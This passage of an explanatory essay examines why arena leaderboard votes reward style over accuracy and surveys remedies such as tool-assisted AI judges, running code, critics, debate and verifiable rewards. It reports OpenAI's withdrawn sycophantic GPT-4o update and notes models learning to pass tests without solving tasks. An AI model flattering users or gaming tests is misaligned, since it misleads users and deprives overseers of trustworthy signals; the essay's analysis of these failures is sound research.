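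Neither rank shows which version was more accurate, and no one seems to have published a comparison of the two versions' errors. The published battles include the prompts, answers and votes, so a researcher could check the claims in the answers and count how often voters preferred the less accurate answer. The researcher could also give the same prompts to the downloadable version to see whether the tuning had made the chat version less accurate.

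Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, argues that this happens partly because voters can no longer judge strong models by content. He once asked the arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India and received two long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points, and he could not say which was better. He expects people to notice quality when they use a model for real work, such as fixing a program, because then they find out whether the answer helped. This is one person's experience, but it suggests one reason a model could rise in the arena and still disappoint its users.

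### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of a similar failure in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The update had added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

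Unlike an arena voter, a ChatGPT user normally rates a single answer and knows which product wrote it. Many users also return to the same assistant for personal advice, so flattery can raise ratings more there than it can for an anonymous model in the arena. A thumbs-up is probably even weaker evidence than a vote that an answer is factually correct, because the user sees no second answer that might contradict it.

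OpenAI's explanation is plausible but rests on the company's own early assessment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. The company has not published results for a version without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from user ratings.

The checks before the launch relied on users' approval too. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. Asking more users whether they like a model is unlikely to reveal sycophancy, because people often like sycophantic answers when they shouldn't.

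OpenAI's account covers flattery and harmful encouragement but gives no figures on factual accuracy. A model that validates users' doubts may well confirm their false beliefs too, but OpenAI does not say whether the withdrawn version made more factual errors than the one before it. At the time, the company used its hallucination tests more to track general progress than to block launches. It has since promised to treat hallucination as a reason to stop a release even when users' reactions look good.

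## Ways to bring correctness back into the signal

A remedy has to add information about which answer is right, either by checking the answers automatically or by making it easier for voters to check them. Style control adds no such information, so it cannot make votes more accurate. Arena's factuality ranking checks answers automatically and gives that check a weight of 25% alongside the votes. Developers can drop the vote where an answer key or a test suite exists.

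### Automatic checks beside the vote

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges web search and the ability to run code. A language model first decides whether each answer contains facts, code or mathematics that a tool could check. The fact-checking tool searches the web for each individual claim, much as Arena's does. The code tool runs the program and can write extra tests, and the mathematics tool runs code to check calculations. The model then reads the results and picks the better answer. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI judge decides.

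To test the system on facts, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 questions, such as what inspired the design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. They planted one to three wrong numbers, names or dates in one answer in each pair. Three non-expert annotators called 18% of pairs a tie and chose the correct answer in 77% of the rest, or about 63% of all pairs. The same model wrote both answers in a similar style, so appearance should have given little hint about which was right. If it gave none, the 77% corresponds to a checking rate of about 54%.

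The table shows how often the AI judges picked the correct answer. Under the detailed prompt, the judge had to write its own answer before comparing the two.

| Pairs | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts with planted errors | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Facts with planted errors | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
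| Competition programming | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

On facts, the detailed prompt alone achieved most of what the tools did, at a much lower cost. With 100 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is too large to tell whether the tools added anything to the prompt or whether the best AI judge was more accurate than the human annotators.

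The tools made the largest difference on code. Without them, every judge did worse than chance, choosing the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs. In each of the 310 pairs, the correct program was an existing solution and the wrong one came from GPT-4. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges, which were also OpenAI models, may have preferred code that resembled their own. Running the programs largely corrected this, but the judges still chose the wrong program in more than a quarter of pairs.

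The tools did not always help. On easy programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. On 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, less often than judges given the detailed prompt without tools. Giving GPT-4o a search engine and a code interpreter without the fixed sequence of steps brought no notable improvement on any of four datasets, though newer models may need less guidance.

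Fact-checking can also require many searches. The system allows up to three per claim by default, so comparing two answers with 15 claims each could take 90. The model judges whether the search results support a claim, and nothing else checks whether the websites are reliable.

Findeis and colleagues did not show the results of these checks to human voters. Voters who saw them might still choose the wrong answer. In an experiment by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, most participants chose an answer they had been told was false. Combining the check with the vote afterwards, as Arena does, avoids this problem but requires someone to decide how much accuracy should count.

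### Letting voters run the code

BigCodeArena lets voters check programs themselves. It runs the code from both answers and shows the results side by side once both have finished, so that a faster model gains no advantage. Voters can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code before they choose. Zhuo and colleagues collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months and kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which the code had run.

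Two experienced programmers then judged 470 of these pairs without seeing the original votes. They ran all the code and had up to 10 minutes per pair. One agreed with 80.4% of the votes and the other with 86.0%. They agreed with each other on 83.2% of the pairs. The voters therefore agreed with the programmers about as often as the programmers agreed with each other.

This is good evidence that the votes were careful, but the experts also stated preferences, so it doesn't show how often voters chose a working program over a broken one. It also doesn't isolate the benefit of running the code, because Zhuo and colleagues had no comparison group that voted without running it, and their voters included 15 recruited volunteers with programming experience who followed detailed guidelines.

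Running a program lets voters see errors such as a crash, a blank page or a button that does nothing. If a tax calculator shows a plausible but wrong amount, voters will notice only if they know the right one. They can also miss errors that appear only with certain inputs. If a program fails on 5% of inputs, a voter who tries three at random has about a 14% chance of seeing a failure.

Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which users interacted with a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Thirty seconds is enough to see whether a page loads, but seldom enough to test how it handles unusual input.

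A software agent can test an application for longer than a voter can. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents click and type through applications before judging them. The researchers collected 412 requirements for games that Arena users had asked a model to build, for example that the player can stand on a platform. In the version tested, 323 were broken and 89 worked. Most of the researchers are affiliated with Arena.

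An agent that could only inspect the code identified 63.0% of the broken requirements, while one that also played the game identified 71.1%. Both recognised just over 90% of the working ones. The paper's headline accuracies, 77.0% for the code-only agent and 81.6% for the one that also played, match the plain average of each agent's rates for broken and working requirements. Since most of the requirements were broken, the share of all requirements each agent judged correctly was lower, at about 69% for the code-only agent and 76% for the one that also played.

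The agent that played still missed 29% of the broken features. The full set may have been relatively easy to find, because Chi and colleagues built it from users' complaints and so included only faults that a user had noticed. They name cost as one of the biggest obstacles to using such agents, because a standard agent calls a model again after every action.

### Critiques and debates

A written critique can point out errors that a quick test would miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to comment on specific passages of an answer. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also accept files in "/safedir2". The function would pass a test with ordinary files,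 but CriticGPT identified the flaw.

To train the critic, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and describe them. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code. Because they knew what the inserted bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. This gave the training process a partial answer key, which the task otherwise lacks.

CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. Those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per answer. Raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for naturally occurring bugs. The second figure is more relevant to an arena, although people had already found those bugs once, which suggests they were easier to spot.

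CriticGPT's comments also described bugs that did not exist. In an arena, a false report could persuade a voter to reject a correct program. Contractors who deleted or edited CriticGPT's comments found about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports, but few volunteers would spend the time this takes. McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of the critiques, not whether readers then chose the right answer.

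*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate helps people choose the correct answer. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a text, and a judge who had not seen the text chose between them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion, reports that human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Letting judges comment between rounds made little difference.

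When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate if two debaters argued opposing sides, but less accurate if a single model argued for one answer, which could be wrong. An opponent can quote a passage that a misleading argument left out, while a judge who hears only one side may not know the passage exists. Something similar happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where a model's arguments became more convincing while its accuracy hardly changed.

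An arena already shows two answers, so adding a round in which each model rebuts the other would be worth trying. It would help less often than the 88% suggests, because most of the mathematics pairs in Arena's data were not mixed. When both answers are wrong, a debate could still produce a confident winner. The debaters in the experiment also had a text to quote from, while two models arguing about a medicine might each cite a source that the voter can't assess. McAleese and colleagues call the reading-comprehension tests used in such research a "toy setting" and argue that these methods still have to be shown to work on realistic tasks.

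### Replacing the vote with an answer key or tests

Training on verifiable rewards removes the voter. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with a key or runs the code against tests. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, however well it reads. Many training methods then compare each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

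Here R_i is the reward for answer i, R̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time would get all eight right in 43% of groups. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge for these groups. The judge compares the reasoning in pairs of answers, and a Bradley-Terry model converts its choices into rewards. On competition mathematics and coding benchmarks, this method improved results by an average of 7.6% over training with verifiable rewards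 alone.

The judge's choices carry some of the same risk as votes. When every answer in a group is wrong, the method gives the highest reward to the wrong answer with the most convincing reasoning. The improved benchmark scores suggest this did little harm overall, probably because the answer key still decided every group that contained both right and wrong answers.

A more serious limit is that few arena prompts have answers that can be checked. Mathematics questions with one verifiable answer make up only about 2% of the prompts in Arena's 2025 release, and users rarely supply an answer key or tests. Developers can instead collect problems that have answers, which is a good way to train a model on mathematics, but these problems don't cover most of what people ask in an arena.

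Tests can also be wrong. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) examines programming tasks taken from real software projects, in which the tests must fail before the official fix and pass after it. Some task descriptions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions, and some tests required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake, so a correct program could fail them. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites several recent studies that found tests that rejected correct programs and tests that accepted incorrect ones.

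Alibaba's Qwen Team used an AI agent to filter out programming tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two programming benchmarks and left a third about the same. The agent found it harder to judge whether the tests matched the instructions. When its best version approved a task on that basis, it was right about 76% of the time, so some bad tests remained. Models can also learn to pass tests without solving the task, so the team had to monitor how its models reached their solutions as well as whether they passed.

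### Tasks without a key

Many requests, such as designing a web page, have no complete set of tests. For these, *The Verification Horizon* describes rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria covering function, appearance, layout and ease of use. An AI agent opens the page in a browser and uses it before scoring each criterion. The team reports that this agent is harder to exploit than a judge that only reads the code, which a model can exploit by writing longer programs. For large projects, an agent inspects the finished code against the specification. Training on data selected by this agent gave better results than training on a random sample of the same size.

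The Qwen Team also trains on feedback from users, whom it calls the most faithful verifiers because they know what they wanted. This improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one, but outsiders can't check these benchmarks. The argument for relying on users is reasonable when someone uses a coding agent at work and reports that the program still crashes. It is much weaker for factual questions, because knowing what you want to find out doesn't help you recognise a false answer. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows what can go wrong when training gives more weight to users' approval.

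Chi and colleagues tried to make votes a better training signal by changing the reward model's input. Using 20,160 human preferences, they trained one reward model on the code of web applications and another on recordings of software operating the applications. They then used each to train a small language model. When the reward was based on recordings instead of code, the share of applications that failed to build fell from 18.7% to 11.5%, and the programs were 35.7% shorter.

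These are real improvements in whether the software works at all. But both reward models predicted which application people would prefer, and both training runs separately penalized applications that failed to build or appear on screen. An application that runs smoothly but calculates the wrong total could therefore still earn a high reward. Arena's own automated judge measured the gain in overall quality, so that gain needs an independent test.

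### Choosing who votes on what

An arena could send difficult questions to people who can check the answers. The controlled tests suggest this would help. In Wu and Aji's experiment, experts were much better than the crowd at rejecting answers with major errors. Surge AI's Antidote leaderboard already relies on experts.

Even experts need time to judge answers reliably. The specialists Huang and colleagues tested became reliable only after repeated auditing. At four minutes per pair, reviewing 1,000 pairs takes about 67 hours. OpenAI's contractors spent 50 minutes per answer on code, and at that rate 1,000 answers take more than 800 hours.

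Another proposal is to add a "cannot tell" button. Arena and BigCodeArena both offer "tie" and "both bad", but a tie may mean either that the two answers are equally good or that the voter cannot tell which is better. A tie also affects the ratings, whereas a "cannot tell" vote would not.

In the earlier example with two models, the more accurate model trailed by 38 points on the harder prompts when 30% of voters checked the answers. If everyone who had not checked pressed the new button, only the votes of people who had checked would remain. The arena would lose 70% of its votes, but the more accurate model would lead by 36 points.

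Real voters would not use the button so reliably. A voter with a false belief will think they can tell which response is correct. Others may choose a winner anyway, as most did when the prompt was only a greeting. It might work better to ask voters whether they know the answer before they see the two responses, because a fluent response can make them overconfident. An arena would need to test this proposal too.

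Arenas could also test voters on pairs whose correct answer is known to find out who is reliable. *RSI Arena* did this only with off-topic answers. Testing whether voters can spot errors would take more pairs than most volunteers are likely to accept. After 20 pairs, the measured success rate of a voter who is right 74% of the time would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. An arena could reduce this uncertainty by pooling results for groups of voters, such as people who say they are programmers.

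Giving less weight to votes on hard prompts seems less promising. Suppose half the prompts come from the easier set in the example and half from the harder set, and voters check 60% of mixed pairs in the easier set and 10% in the harder one. The more accurate model then wins 43.1% of all votes. Weighting each vote by the checking rate for its set raises this to 44.2%, compared with 51.4% if voters checked every mixed pair. The weighting discards most of the information from the prompts where the two models differ most in accuracy, and it doesn't reduce the influence of style on the other prompts.

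Expert time would probably be more useful on prompts where AI graders disagree. Jung and colleagues used two AI graders, which disagreed on 630 of the mathematics prompts. At four minutes each, an expert could settle all of them in 42 hours. Errors that both graders made would still get through, so the expert would also have to check a random sample of the prompts on which the graders agreed.
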